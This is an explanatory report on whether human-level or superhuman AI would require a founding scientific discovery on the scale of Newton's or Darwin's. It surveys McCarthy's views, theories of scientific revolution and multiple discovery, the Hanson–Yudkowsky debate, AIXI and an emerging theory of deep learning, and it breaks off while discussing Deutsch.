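# Whether human-level or superhuman AI would require a scientific breakthrough comparable to Newton's or Darwin's

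## The claim and the argument behind it

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive work people can do. Superhuman AI means a system that clearly exceeds the best people across that range, not only in one field such as chess. Researchers have pursued human-level AI since the 1950s without agreeing on what the obstacles are. Some think it requires a scientific discovery as large as Isaac Newton's mechanics, which explained falling bodies, tides and the motion of planets with one set of laws, or Charles Darwin's theory of evolution by natural selection. Others expect one or two ordinary breakthroughs to be enough, and still others think no breakthrough is necessary, only more of what engineers already do.

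Much of this disagreement is about the size of the advance required, so this report distinguishes three sizes. A founding theory is a discovery on Newton's or Darwin's scale, one that explains a whole domain by a few principles and changes what questions people ask about it. A new method is a mid-sized advance that makes a new line of engineering possible without supplying a new theory of its subject. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is an example. Ordinary engineering is improvement by known means, such as more computation, better data, tuning, and combining existing parts.

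### What present systems are

The dispute now centers on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train it first to predict text, then to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

The text-prediction stage is called pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word or piece that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 1% gives about 4.6. The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words. Nobody programs in the rules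 of grammar or the facts of chemistry; the network learns as much of each as it does because that lowers the penalty.

Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a network design from 2017. At each position in a text, a transformer weighs all the earlier words by their relevance to the current one, an operation called attention. During training, it processes all the positions in a passage at once, which made it practical to train on enormous amounts of text.

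Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the results, and training makes the behavior behind high scores more likely. This works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, data and parameters without changing the method much.

As of December 2026, the strongest of these systems work as agents that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer, alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading companies that build them. But their abilities are uneven, people still steer much of their work, and no single system yet covers the full range of human cognitive work. The claim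 that a great discovery is still missing is now a claim about what it would take to close that remaining gap.

### McCarthy's Einsteins

The idea is decades older than the LLM. The person most often quoted for it is John McCarthy (1927–2011), who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, invented the programming language Lisp and founded Stanford's AI laboratory. He seems to have begun as an optimist. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, cites a report that McCarthy started the Stanford project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more doubtful. In a 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon suggested that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which no single component has a simple job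 of its own, and that designing it might take "very penetrating insights".

McCarthy's best-known remark on the subject exists in several versions. In the longest, the field needs 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays, and three-tenths of the money that went into the Manhattan Project. That version appears in BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, a short profile that dates the remark to 1978 and gives no source for it. The earliest version Muehlhauser reports is from a 1977 article and doesn't mention Maxwells or Faradays. McCarthy said there that further progress would take "conceptual breakthroughs", and went on, "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". He wanted the Einsteins first, and he put the wait at five to 500 years. The New York Times, in *John McCarthy, Pioneer in Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 84* (2011), printed a version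 with 1.8 Einsteins and a tenth of the Manhattan Project's resources. McCarthy may well have told the joke more than once with different numbers. The 1977 wording is the safest to repeat because it is the oldest with a date and an occasion attached.

The variants differ in substance. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb, began after physicists had discovered nuclear fission, so the short version describes a very large insight followed by a big but manageable piece of engineering. The long version calls for 8.7 great scientists, five of them Faradays. Michael Faraday was an experimenter whose findings on electricity and magnetism James Clerk Maxwell later put into equations. A field that needs five Faradays lacks basic facts as well as a theory, so one stroke of genius would not be enough.

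McCarthy himself wavered between these two pictures. The science writer George Johnson met him in 1984 at an AI convention in Austin, where companies were selling the first commercial "expert systems", programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. According to Johnson's *Machinery of the Mind* (1984), McCarthy allowed that brilliance might solve the problem, "so that all we lack is one Einstein". But he thought it more likely that AI was one of the difficult sciences, like genetics, and could take just as long to understand. Johnson notes that about a century passed between Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas and the discovery of the structure of DNA.

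In lecture slides twenty years later, McCarthy (2004) gave the same estimate of when human-level AI would come: "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He said that more of the same would not be enough, whether that meant computers a thousand times faster, more entries in CYC (a hand-built database of common-sense facts), or bigger neural networks. "Most likely we need fundamental new ideas", he wrote, and he doubted that his own would be enough.

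McCarthy gave the fullest statement three years later in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), where he answered basic questions for lay readers and warned that not all of the opinions were consensus among researchers. He reported that a few people thought human-level intelligence would come from writing many more programs of the existing kind and assembling vast stores of facts, but that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were required, "and therefore it cannot be predicted when human-level intelligence will be achieved." In his own opinion, the computers of 30 years earlier were already fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

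McCarthy based that report of majority opinion on his wide acquaintance with the field, not on a count of researchers' views. Surveys have since asked researchers similar questions directly. McCarthy did not name Newton or Darwin in any of these statements. Einstein is a comparable figure, but "fundamental new ideas" is plural and doesn't specify how large the ideas must be, so it could mean several advances well short of a founding theory.

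### Versions of the claim

Human-level AI could still be possible under this argument. In his slides, McCarthy answered "Sure" to the question of whether it would ever come, reasoning that science had solved many other difficult problems. People who think a machine cannot have a mind even in principle are making a separate argument, since on their view no scientific breakthrough could give it one.

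Some people who believe a great discovery is needed think human-level AI requires it, while others think only superhuman AI does. If human-level AI requires a discovery, so does superhuman AI, because a system that beats the best people at everything can also match ordinary people at everything. But one could reasonably think that known methods will produce human-level AI by learning from the vast record of human work, and that going well beyond that level across the board will take something new because there is no comparable record to copy.

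The claim also comes in different strengths. If a founding theory is strictly necessary, a single human-level system built without one would refute the claim. A weaker version is that a theory is only likely to be needed. Someone who put that likelihood at 80% would be surprised by such a system, but would already have allowed a 20% chance that no theory was needed. McCarthy's "most likely" makes his claim the weaker one, although people who quote him tend to drop the qualifier.

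In the stricter version of the claim, the discovery would have to be a theory of intelligence itself, an account of what thinking is and why it works. The physicist David Deutsch, for example, holds that the missing piece is a philosophical understanding of how people create explanations. In the looser version, any very large idea would count, such as the new kind of computer Shannon imagined or a learning procedure far better than today's. An inventor could find such a procedure without knowing why it produced intelligence, and that would satisfy only the looser version.

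These choices are independent, so they give eight versions of the claim. The strongest is that a theory of intelligence is strictly necessary for human-level AI, and the weakest is that superhuman AI will probably need some very large idea. Evidence could refute the strong version while barely affecting the weak one, and it is easy to defend the weak version while drawing conclusions from the strong one.

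People often confuse these questions with whether an AI system could itself do what Newton did. Ordinary engineering might produce an AI that makes discoveries on that scale. Building a human-level AI might also require a founding theory even if the AI never made such a discovery, as most people never do. The fact that no AI has yet produced a new theory of gravity therefore does not settle what it takes to build human-level AI. It would matter more for superhuman AI, which has to exceed the best scientists as well as everyone else.

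### The five premises

The strongest version of the claim is that human-level AI strictly requires a theory of intelligence. The argument for this version, which people seldom write out in full, is as follows.

1. Human intelligence rests on a principle we do not yet know.
2. A machine cannot match human intelligence without that principle.
3. People must understand the principle before they can build the machine.
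4. Finding the principle would be a discovery on Newton's or Darwin's scale.
5. Such discoveries are rare and nobody can schedule them, so human-level AI is distant, or at least impossible to date.

The steps do connect. If intelligence rests on an unknown principle, and a machine needs that principle to match us, then no human-level machine can exist without it. Premise 3 adds that the builders must first find and understand the principle. Premise 4 specifies the size of that discovery, and premise 5 gives the consequence for when such a machine could arrive.

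The distinction between premises 2 and 3 is important because a machine might work by a principle that its makers could not state. McCarthy doubted this because, he argued, programs have plenty of speed and memory, but their abilities correspond to the mechanisms their designers understand well enough to program. In his view, when a machine does worse than people, or needs a great deal of computation to do as well, its designers have failed to understand something. His example was Go, which computers played very badly in 2007. Human players mentally divide a Go position into parts, analyze each one separately and then consider how they interact. Chess programs made up for lacking this skill by searching enormous numbers of moves, but McCarthy thought Go programs played badly because they lacked it.

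This is persuasive for programs that people write by hand, but much less so for trained networks, since nobody writes the mechanisms into them. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players with neural networks that had learned from human games and from playing against itself. Its designers had not programmed in the skill McCarthy described, though the networks may have learned something like it on their own. McCarthy had allowed for learning systems in the 2004 slides, where he noted that "a learning or evolutionary system" might reach human-level performance "without the understanding" of how to represent the information needed to achieve goals. He expected people to have that understanding if the formal-logic approach he favored ever reached human-level AI. So the best-known advocate of new ideas allowed exceptions to premise 3, even though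 he thought bigger neural networks would not be enough.

Premise 4 can be false even if the first three are true. Suppose McCarthy's comparison with genetics is right, and understanding intelligence takes a long series of findings, none of them on Newton's scale. People would still have to understand the mind before they could build one. But that understanding would come from a whole field's steady work, and forecasters could at least try to extrapolate from the field's past progress.

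The last premise supports two conclusions. Great discoveries are rare, which is a reason to expect a long wait, and nobody can predict when they will happen, so we can't know how long the wait will be. McCarthy drew only the second conclusion. His range of five to 500 years, counted from his 2004 slides, runs from 2009 to 2504. Someone who takes that range seriously isn't justified in saying that human-level AI is far off, only that nobody knows when it will arrive.

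## What a discovery on Newton's or Darwin's scale is, and whether intelligence could have one

The fourth premise of the argument is that finding the missing principle of intelligence would rank with the work of Newton or Darwin. Testing this requires a way to distinguish a discovery of that size from one that is merely important. It also requires a reason to think intelligence could have a founding theory, because many subjects have none. Dentistry, for example, has advanced enormously without one, and nobody expects one.

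### The marks of a founding theory

Newton's *Principia* (1687) rests on three laws of motion and one law of gravitation, which apply everywhere, on Earth and in the heavens. Its success ended the Aristotelian view that the two obey different principles. The laws also gave astronomers new questions. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they asked what unseen body was pulling on it, calculated where it must be, and found Neptune in 1846. Engineers still use Newton's laws to plan spacecraft flights, although Einstein showed that the laws are only approximately true.

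Darwin's theory is just as compact. In *Review of Darwin's Dangerous Idea by Daniel C. Dennett*, Mitchell says in one sentence that species had a common ancestor and changed adaptively over time through natural selection on heritable traits that vary. The theory applies to every living thing. It displaced the belief that a creator had made each species separately and led naturalists to ask what ancestors an organ came from and what advantage it had given them. Medical researchers still use it, for example to study how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics.

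Newton's and Darwin's theories each cover a broad domain with few principles. Both overturned an accepted view, gave researchers new questions and have stayed in use. Neither was complete, since Newton could not explain how gravity acts across empty space and Darwin had no correct account of how offspring inherit traits. A founding theory of intelligence could likewise leave most of the mechanisms for other people to work out.

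Ricón's blog post *Darwin-level insights* (2020) used only two of these features, a large domain and the overturning of a widely held belief. His other examples are heliocentrism, Newtonian mechanics, modern chemistry, quantum mechanics together with general relativity, and the general theory of computation. He found nothing comparable in recent biology. The gene-editing tool CRISPR and the mapping of the human genome are useful but overturned little. Cancer immunotherapy did refute the common belief that the immune system can't fight tumors because they consist of the body's own cells. However, it concerns only one bodily system in some kinds of organism. Ricón also suspected that scientists have grown used to having their views overturned, so a revolution today might surprise them less.

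The idea that a great theory changes the questions scientists ask comes mainly from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* summarizes his account. A science normally works under a "paradigm" that supplies its puzzles and the tools for solving them. If some puzzles resist solution and researchers lose confidence that the paradigm can handle these anomalies, the science enters a crisis, and a revolution follows if a rival paradigm takes over. Kuhn's account is a less reliable standard than its fame suggests. The same encyclopedia's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) reports that scholars dispute whether any revolution in Kuhn's strict sense has ever happened, and that nobody has an adequate general theory of revolutions. Closer study shows that every supposed revolutionary relied heavily on predecessors.

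The historian Herbert Butterfield used "scientific revolution" in another sense that suits this question better, to mean a major event that founds a field. Such an event doesn't have to overthrow an accepted theory, because the field may not have one. Research on intelligence is arguably in that position, with many schools and no accepted general theory. Overturning a view can therefore count in a discovery's favor, but it isn't strictly necessary.

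In *Conceptual Revolutions*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (1993) examined scientific revolutions in which one whole system of concepts replaced another, including Newton's mechanics, Darwin's theory, Lavoisier's chemistry and plate tectonics. Thagard (1989) had earlier built a program called ECHO to model how scientists choose between rival theories. It represents each proposition as a unit in a network, with links that strengthen propositions that fit together and weaken those that conflict. It selects the theory that coheres best, judged by how much the theory explains, how simple it is and what analogies support it. ECHO can compare oxygen with phlogiston, or evolution with creationism, but there is no such pair of unified theories of intelligence for it to compare. The psychology chapter of *Conceptual Revolutions* is titled "Revolutions in psychology?", and no other chapter on a particular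 science has a title that ends in a question mark.

*Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues, 2026) uses American patents from 1982 to 2015 to test whether a discovery must meet every criterion or whether a very high score on one can make up for a low score on another. The paper ranks each patent from 0 to 1 on impact, novelty and its tendency to make earlier work obsolete, then combines the ranks with a formula called the generalized mean. One setting of the formula gives the ordinary average, so ranks of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60 yield 0.86. An extreme setting gives the lowest rank, 0.60. The extreme setting did best at picking out inventions honored by the National Inventors Hall of Fame, which means that great impact could not make up for middling novelty. The study excludes changes of worldview such as Newtonian mechanics, so the result applies to them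 only by analogy, but it is some reason to distrust a claim of greatness that rests on usefulness alone.

### Five test cases

Of the five advances in the table below, backpropagation and the transformer belong to modern AI, and the other three come from outside it. In 1936 Alan Turing defined computation as what a very simple machine can do by reading and writing symbols on a tape, and proved that one such machine could imitate all the others. In 1948 Claude Shannon showed how to measure information in bits, and how fast a noisy channel can carry it with as few errors as one likes. James Watson and Francis Crick published the double-helix structure of DNA in 1953. Backpropagation calculates how much each parameter in a many-layered network contributed to an error, so that training can adjust that parameter.

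| Advance | Broad domain | Few principles | Overturned a view | New questions | Lasting use | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's computability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founding theory |
| Shannon's information theory | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Probably a founding theory |
| Structure of DNA | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Backpropagation | As a tool | A procedure, not an explanation | Partly | Some | Yes | New method |
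| Transformer | As a tool | A design, not an explanation | Partly | Some | Nine years so far | New method |

Turing's universal machine is the clearest case. Shadbolt (2022) writes in *From So Simple a Beginning* that all modern computing devices rest on it. Ricón lists general computation as having overturned the belief that simple mechanical operations could never add up to complex thought. If that is right, part of a theory of intelligence has existed since 1936. If thinking is computation, then some program can think, but Turing's proof does not help us find that program.

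Shannon's theory is harder to place because it overturned a view that few people outside engineering held. Engineers had assumed that reducing errors on a noisy line required sending more slowly or with more power. Shannon proved that, below a certain rate, suitable coding could make errors as rare as one liked. *Inventing modern invention* (2024), a study of industrial laboratories, counts information theory as an entirely new academic subfield. That seems modest compared with Darwin's achievement, but the theory's mathematics has spread widely. For example, the penalty used to train an LLM, the negative logarithm of a probability, is Shannon's measure of information.

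DNA is a doubtful case for a different reason. The discovery of its structure made it obvious how a cell could copy its genes, and led biologists to ask how the sequence codes for proteins. But the structure is a fact about one molecule, and it filled in the mechanism of inheritance within a framework that Darwin and Mendel had already supplied. The discovery could be seen as founding molecular biology or as completing their theory, and Ricón lists it only as a contender.

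Backpropagation and the transformer don't meet the stricter version of the claim, which demands a theory, because neither explains anything about intelligence. Backpropagation applies the chain rule, a standard piece of calculus. It did help overturn a pessimistic view of neural networks. Shadbolt recounts that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that single-layer networks could compute only a limited range of functions, a limit that networks with more layers later escaped. Backpropagation might still count under the looser version of the claim, which accepts any very large idea. The transformer, whatever its measured effect on progress, may not be unique. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which an older kind of vision network performed about as well as transformers once researchers matched the computation,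 data and training recipe. In image generation, two different designs given the same random starting noise produced nearly identical pictures.

### Whether it takes a Newton

Newton and Darwin each had a contemporary who independently reached the same idea. Their cases therefore fit poorly with the picture of a lone genius who appears by luck, which gives the fifth premise, that nobody can schedule such discoveries, much of its appeal. Newton developed the calculus in the mid-1660s, and Gottfried Leibniz developed it independently about ten years later. Darwin arrived at natural selection in 1838 and was still preparing a long book on it in 1858, when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay from the Malay Archipelago containing the same idea. Darwin and Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus on how populations outgrow their food supply.

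Such coincidences are common. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* cites a 1922 list by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas that has nearly 150 of them. Backpropagation could be added, since several researchers worked it out separately between 1970 and the mid-1980s. The sociologist Robert Merton argued from such cases that all discoveries are in principle "multiples", meaning that several people make them independently, and that single discoveries are the ones that need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* repeats one of his examples, Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished. Other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing of his.

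In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem. He was more careful than people who quote him usually are, and added that this holds only under conditions that were "still poorly identified". Historians know who solved a problem but seldom how many others tried and failed, so nobody could say how many scientists, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton also thought genius mattered, because a great scientist does what would otherwise take a considerable number of lesser ones and is therefore involved in many multiple discoveries.

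Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to test Merton on a large scale. Merton had 264 cases, and the largest later collection, 1,434, took a decade of searching by hand. Li and colleagues turned to the citations among some 40 million journal articles and used a measure called the disruption index:

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, $N_j$ the number that cite both, and $N_k$ the number that cite only the references. A high score means that later authors cite the new paper but not the work it built on. The researchers selected 12,564 influential papers with high scores and looked for groups that had displaced the same earlier work. They found many such groups, some very large. If each discoverer had a small, independent chance of success, as in the model Merton used, large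 groups should almost never occur. Their existence suggests that some problems become ready to be solved and attract many people at once.

This supports Merton's main idea but does not prove it. Two papers that displace the same predecessor may address the same problem but report different discoveries. One of the paper's examples is also doubtful. Li and colleagues treat the 1953 DNA papers by Watson and Crick and by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as independent, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they published. Their other main example, Turing's and Alonzo Church's 1936 work on the limits of computation, is sounder. Merton's hypothesis is also hard to refute. According to the historian of science Brooke, it counts lone discoveries as multiples that somebody forestalled by publishing first, and any lone discovery can be redescribed that way.

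Without Newton, calculus would have been discovered about ten years later, and without Darwin, natural selection about twenty years later, although this comparison includes only cases where a second discoverer did turn up. These short delays weaken the idea that AI depends on the birth of one extraordinary person. Many people now work on AI, and by Merton's reasoning at least one of them should before long find a principle that is within reach of present knowledge. But multiple discovery can't show whether the principle is within reach. Even a thousand naturalists might have failed to discover natural selection before geologists had shown how old the Earth was.

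### Physics, lawlessness or engineering

All this assumes that there is a discovery on that scale to make about intelligence. In Scientific American's *Is the age of scientific genius over?*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar thinks there is room for one. He was replying to the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who doubted that anyone would found another basic discipline or, outside physics, bring about another revolution. Jogalekar wrote that scientists know the brain's components and have a fair idea of how they connect, but have no overall theory linking neurons to larger modules and to behavior. Filling that gap, however, may take one theory or many separate findings.

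The best-known exchange on this point took place at Tufts University in March 1978. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who hosted it, describes it in *Chomsky Contra Darwin*, a part of his book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked artificial intelligence, and the AI researchers Roger Schank and Terry Winograd defended it. Schank was writing programs to understand ordinary conversation, which required a way to represent the jumble of trivial facts that people rely on when they talk. His critics first called the project a mistake in principle. By the end, Chomsky had conceded that Schank might be right and that human thought might come from hundreds or thousands of "jerry-built gizmos" working together, but he said this would be a shame because psychology would then not be interesting.

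Chomsky saw two interesting possibilities for psychology. It could be like physics, with a few deep and elegant laws explaining its regularities, or it could have no laws, in which case novelists would be the people to study the mind. Marvin Minsky, his colleague at MIT and a founder of AI, replied that only a humanities professor could overlook a third: "psychology could turn out to be like engineering."

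Minsky's remark is a joke at Chomsky's expense, but it is also a serious objection to the fourth premise. A car has a fuel system, brakes and a gearbox, each with its own principles, and someone who understands all of them understands the car without needing a general law of cars. If minds are like that, researchers are missing many separate parts rather than a principle of intelligence. Chomsky's concession matters here too, because he gave no evidence against the gizmos. He said he would find them disappointing, but preferring elegant theories doesn't show that a subject has one.

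### Many tools or a few insights

Thirty years later the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this at greater length, mostly on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They were debating whether a single AI project could suddenly outstrip the rest of the world, which depended on what a capable mind consists of. Hanson, who had spent years as an AI researcher, thought such a mind was mostly a vast stock of knowledge and small tools that each help a little and that many groups build up over time. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into how minds work to matter far more.

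Yudkowsky's main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two lineages separated only several million years ago, and their brains have much the same parts. He thought evolution had not had time to add many complicated new tools, so a few changes to a general design must explain why humans went to the Moon while chimpanzees use sticks to catch termites. Hanson attributed the difference to culture. Once people could pass on what they learned, each generation started with more methods than the last, and on his account this accumulated content made the Moon landing possible.

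Hanson also questioned whether "intelligence" names one thing. In a 2011 blog post, he imagined people worrying that someone would discover a general theory of "betterness" and use it to make everything better at once. Nobody expects such a theory, because better shoes and better laws have little in common beyond our approval. He suspected that "intelligence" was likewise a summary word for many separate abilities. Shadbolt similarly called intelligence a "polythetic" concept, meaning that its instances have overlapping features, but no one feature is common to all of them. Yudkowsky had an answer in his definition of intelligence as efficient optimization across domains, or the power to bring about chosen outcomes in many settings without using too many resources. Beavers evolved to build dams and bees to build hives, but people are good at both without having evolved specifically for either.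 A list of separate skills doesn't obviously explain that versatility.

LLMs provide some evidence for both Hanson's view and Yudkowsky's. One training method produces a system that can discuss law, write software and prove theorems, which suggests a general principle. But the method yields nothing until engineers apply it to trillions of words of accumulated human content. The physicist Dan Roberts described the same contrast in a 2024 interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*. He said that a network's equations are simple and take few lines of code, but that the network does something only with the right values for a very large number of weights. LLMs required fewer insights than Hanson's view suggests, and depended more on content than Yudkowsky's suggests. Even if Yudkowsky was right, each of his insights might be no larger than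 a new method, and the same is true of McCarthy's "fundamental new ideas".

Darwin's theory suggests that a mind could be a heap of gadgets and still have an elegant explanation. Living bodies are full of makeshift parts. In the human eye, the nerve fibers run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. No elegant law describes the eye, but an elegant theory describes natural selection, the process that produced it and every other organ. Similarly, a mind could be a collection of thousands of makeshift tools, as Schank thought, but acquire them through a process that follows a few principles. A founding theory of intelligence would then be a theory of learning, as the two most developed candidates roughly are.

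### AIXI

A founding theory can be in print for some time before people recognize its importance. The Linnean Society of London heard the papers by Darwin and Wallace in July 1858, and the following May its president told members that the past year had brought no striking discoveries of the kind that revolutionize a science. The founding theory of intelligence could likewise have been published already without being recognized.

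The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a candidate in 2000 and set it out at length in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). He called it AIXI. It is a formula for the best possible action of an agent that knows nothing in advance about the world it is in:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

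At each step $i$, the agent takes an action $a_i$, then receives an observation $o_i$ and a numerical reward $r_i$. The current step is $k$ and the last is $m$.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that represents a hypothesis about how the world works. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, which runs $q$ with the agent's actions as input. The last sum includes only the programs that respond to those actions with exactly the given observations and rewards. The steps before $k$ have already happened, so any program that gets the agent's actual history wrong drops out, which is how AIXI learns. A program $\ell(q)$ bits long has a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple hypotheses count for far more than complicated ones. The sum of the weights serves as a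 probability for the given observations and rewards.

The square bracket contains the total reward from now until the end. Each $\sum$ to its left adds up the possible observations and rewards at one future step, weighted by their probability, and each $\max$ represents the agent then choosing its best available action. The $\arg\max$ at the far left gives the present action with the highest final total. AIXI therefore considers every computable world that fits its experience, favors the simple ones, and does whatever leads to the most expected reward.

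Nobody can run Hutter's agent, AIXI, because computing its weights would require finding out which of infinitely many programs reproduce the agent's history. Some of these programs run forever without producing the next output, and Turing's results imply that no general procedure can identify them all in advance. Hutter also described a computable version that considers only programs up to a length $l$ and a running time $t$, but its computing time per step grows in proportion to $t \cdot 2^l$, so each extra bit of length doubles it. In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built a practical approximation that learned tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker and a reduced version of Pac-Man.

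AIXI does well on two of the five criteria. Its domain is extremely broad, and it has only two principles, a preference for simple explanations and the pursuit of reward. Its critics say it leaves out what needs explaining, which is how a mind with limited computing power finds good actions. Perfect play in chess can also be defined briefly, as examining every possible continuation to the end of the game and choosing the best. That definition is correct, but it doesn't explain how a grandmaster finds a good move in ten seconds. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as adapting to the world with insufficient knowledge and resources. By that definition, a theory that assumes unlimited computing power omits the problem that minds exist to solve.

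A more technical objection is that AIXI stands outside the world it reasons about, whereas a real mind is part of its world and can be damaged or altered by it. Another is that program lengths depend on which universal machine one picks. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that an unlucky choice can make AIXI behave badly indefinitely, because it can assign a high probability to disaster following any departure from some fixed routine. They concluded that the usual claims of AIXI's optimality hold only relative to the chosen machine. AIXI has been useful to theorists as a definition of an ideal, but engineers have not built today's AI systems from it, and psychologists have not used it to explain people.

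### A mechanics of learning

The other candidate starts from systems that exist. Simon and colleagues, fourteen researchers in all, argued in April 2026 that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and they proposed to call it "learning mechanics". Its subject is the training process. A network's parameters, written together as $\theta$, change at each step by the rule

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

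where $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty for errors, $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Simon and colleagues compare this to an equation of motion, with the network moving through the space of possible parameters much as a body moves under a force. They point out that researchers can measure every quantity involved, which is more than most sciences can hope for. In their view the obstacle is complexity, since billions of parameters interact with one another and with data that nobody can describe simply.

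They offer five kinds of evidence that something simple underlies the complexity. Researchers have found simplified networks whose training they can solve exactly. They have also found limiting cases, such as infinitely wide networks, in which the mathematics becomes manageable. They have found simple empirical laws, most importantly that error falls as a power of model size, data and computation. They have begun to explain the settings that engineers used to find by trial and error. And different networks, trained on different data, often develop similar internal representations, although how similar they look depends on the measure.

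The work on settings shows what such a theory can already do. With the usual setup, the best learning rate gets smaller as a network gets wider, so a value that works on a small model fails on a large one. Theorists wrote the rate as $\eta = \eta_0 \cdot \text{width}^c$ and studied how different exponents affect training as the width goes to infinity. Apart from cases where training becomes unstable or has no effect, they found only two outcomes. The network's internal features either stay fixed or keep developing. Scaling the settings so that features develop also keeps the best rate nearly constant across widths. Engineers can therefore tune the rate on a small model, which takes less compute, and use the same value for a very large one.

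That is a real prediction, but it is far from the *Principia*. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that understanding remains primitive and that theory plays little part in daily practice. They compare the field's empirical laws to those of Kepler and Boyle, among others. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Newton derived the ellipses from more basic laws. No one can yet derive the exponents in the scaling laws from first principles across realistic cases, and Simon and colleagues list this among ten problems that they expect a mechanics of learning to solve within a decade. They also address the objection that people have searched for such a theory for decades without success. They reply that large networks worth studying are recent, that many more scientists now work on the problem, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop.

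If they succeed, learning mechanics would have a few principles, many new questions and practical uses, and it might extend beyond machines if brains learn in related ways. It would still be a theory of how networks learn, stated in terms of averages and error rates. Simon and colleagues distinguish three levels of study, which they liken to physics, biology and psychology. They place their own theory at the level of physics, and a model's abilities and goals at the level of psychology. Someone who wants an account of what thinking is could fairly object that this theory doesn't give one. One could reply that Newton founded mechanics without explaining the cause of gravity. The theory is also being developed after the machines it describes, as thermodynamics was after the steam engine, so if it is the missing founding theory, engineers have already made a lot of progress without it.

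### The blade of grass

In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant called it absurd to hope for another Newton who could explain even a blade of grass by natural laws alone, without appeal to purpose. He admired Newton's physics and as a young man had used it to explain how the solar system might have formed. But the parts of a living thing seemed to him to exist for the sake of the whole, and he did not think human beings could understand that as the result of mechanical causes alone.

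Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* 69 years later. In 1868 the German biologist Ernst Haeckel called him the Newton whom Kant had thought impossible, and many people have repeated the compliment. This is a reason to be wary of arguing that intelligence can't have a founding theory because nobody can imagine one. Kant was as able a thinker as anyone who has made that kind of argument, and most biologists think he was wrong about purpose in nature.

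Some philosophers think Haeckel was too generous. Natural selection explains how grasses came to have parts that suit their way of life, given plants that already grow and reproduce, but not how a seed turns into a blade of grass. That explanation has come from thousands of people working in genetics, cell biology and biochemistry, none of them regarded as another Newton, and it is still incomplete. McCarthy's comparison of AI with genetics fits this work on how grass grows. There may be a compact theory of how learning produces abilities, but explaining what those abilities are and how they work may take a much longer account that no single discovery will supply.

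## Arguments that a basic idea is still missing

The first two premises of the argument are that human intelligence rests on a principle nobody yet knows, and that a machine can't match people without it. An argument could support these premises by naming an ability people have and explaining why present machines lack it, but a vague sense that something is missing supports neither. The best-known arguments of this kind concern four abilities: creating explanations, seeing mathematical truth, inventing hypotheses and learning quickly.

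### Deutsch on creating explanations

In an essay for the online magazine *Aeon*, published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012), the physicist and quantum computing pioneer David Deutsch first argues that human-level AI must be possible. He says the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory to imitate any physical object as accurately as anyone likes. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do whatever a brain does. This argument shows that such a program exists, but not how large it is or how anyone could find it. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denies that such a program exists.

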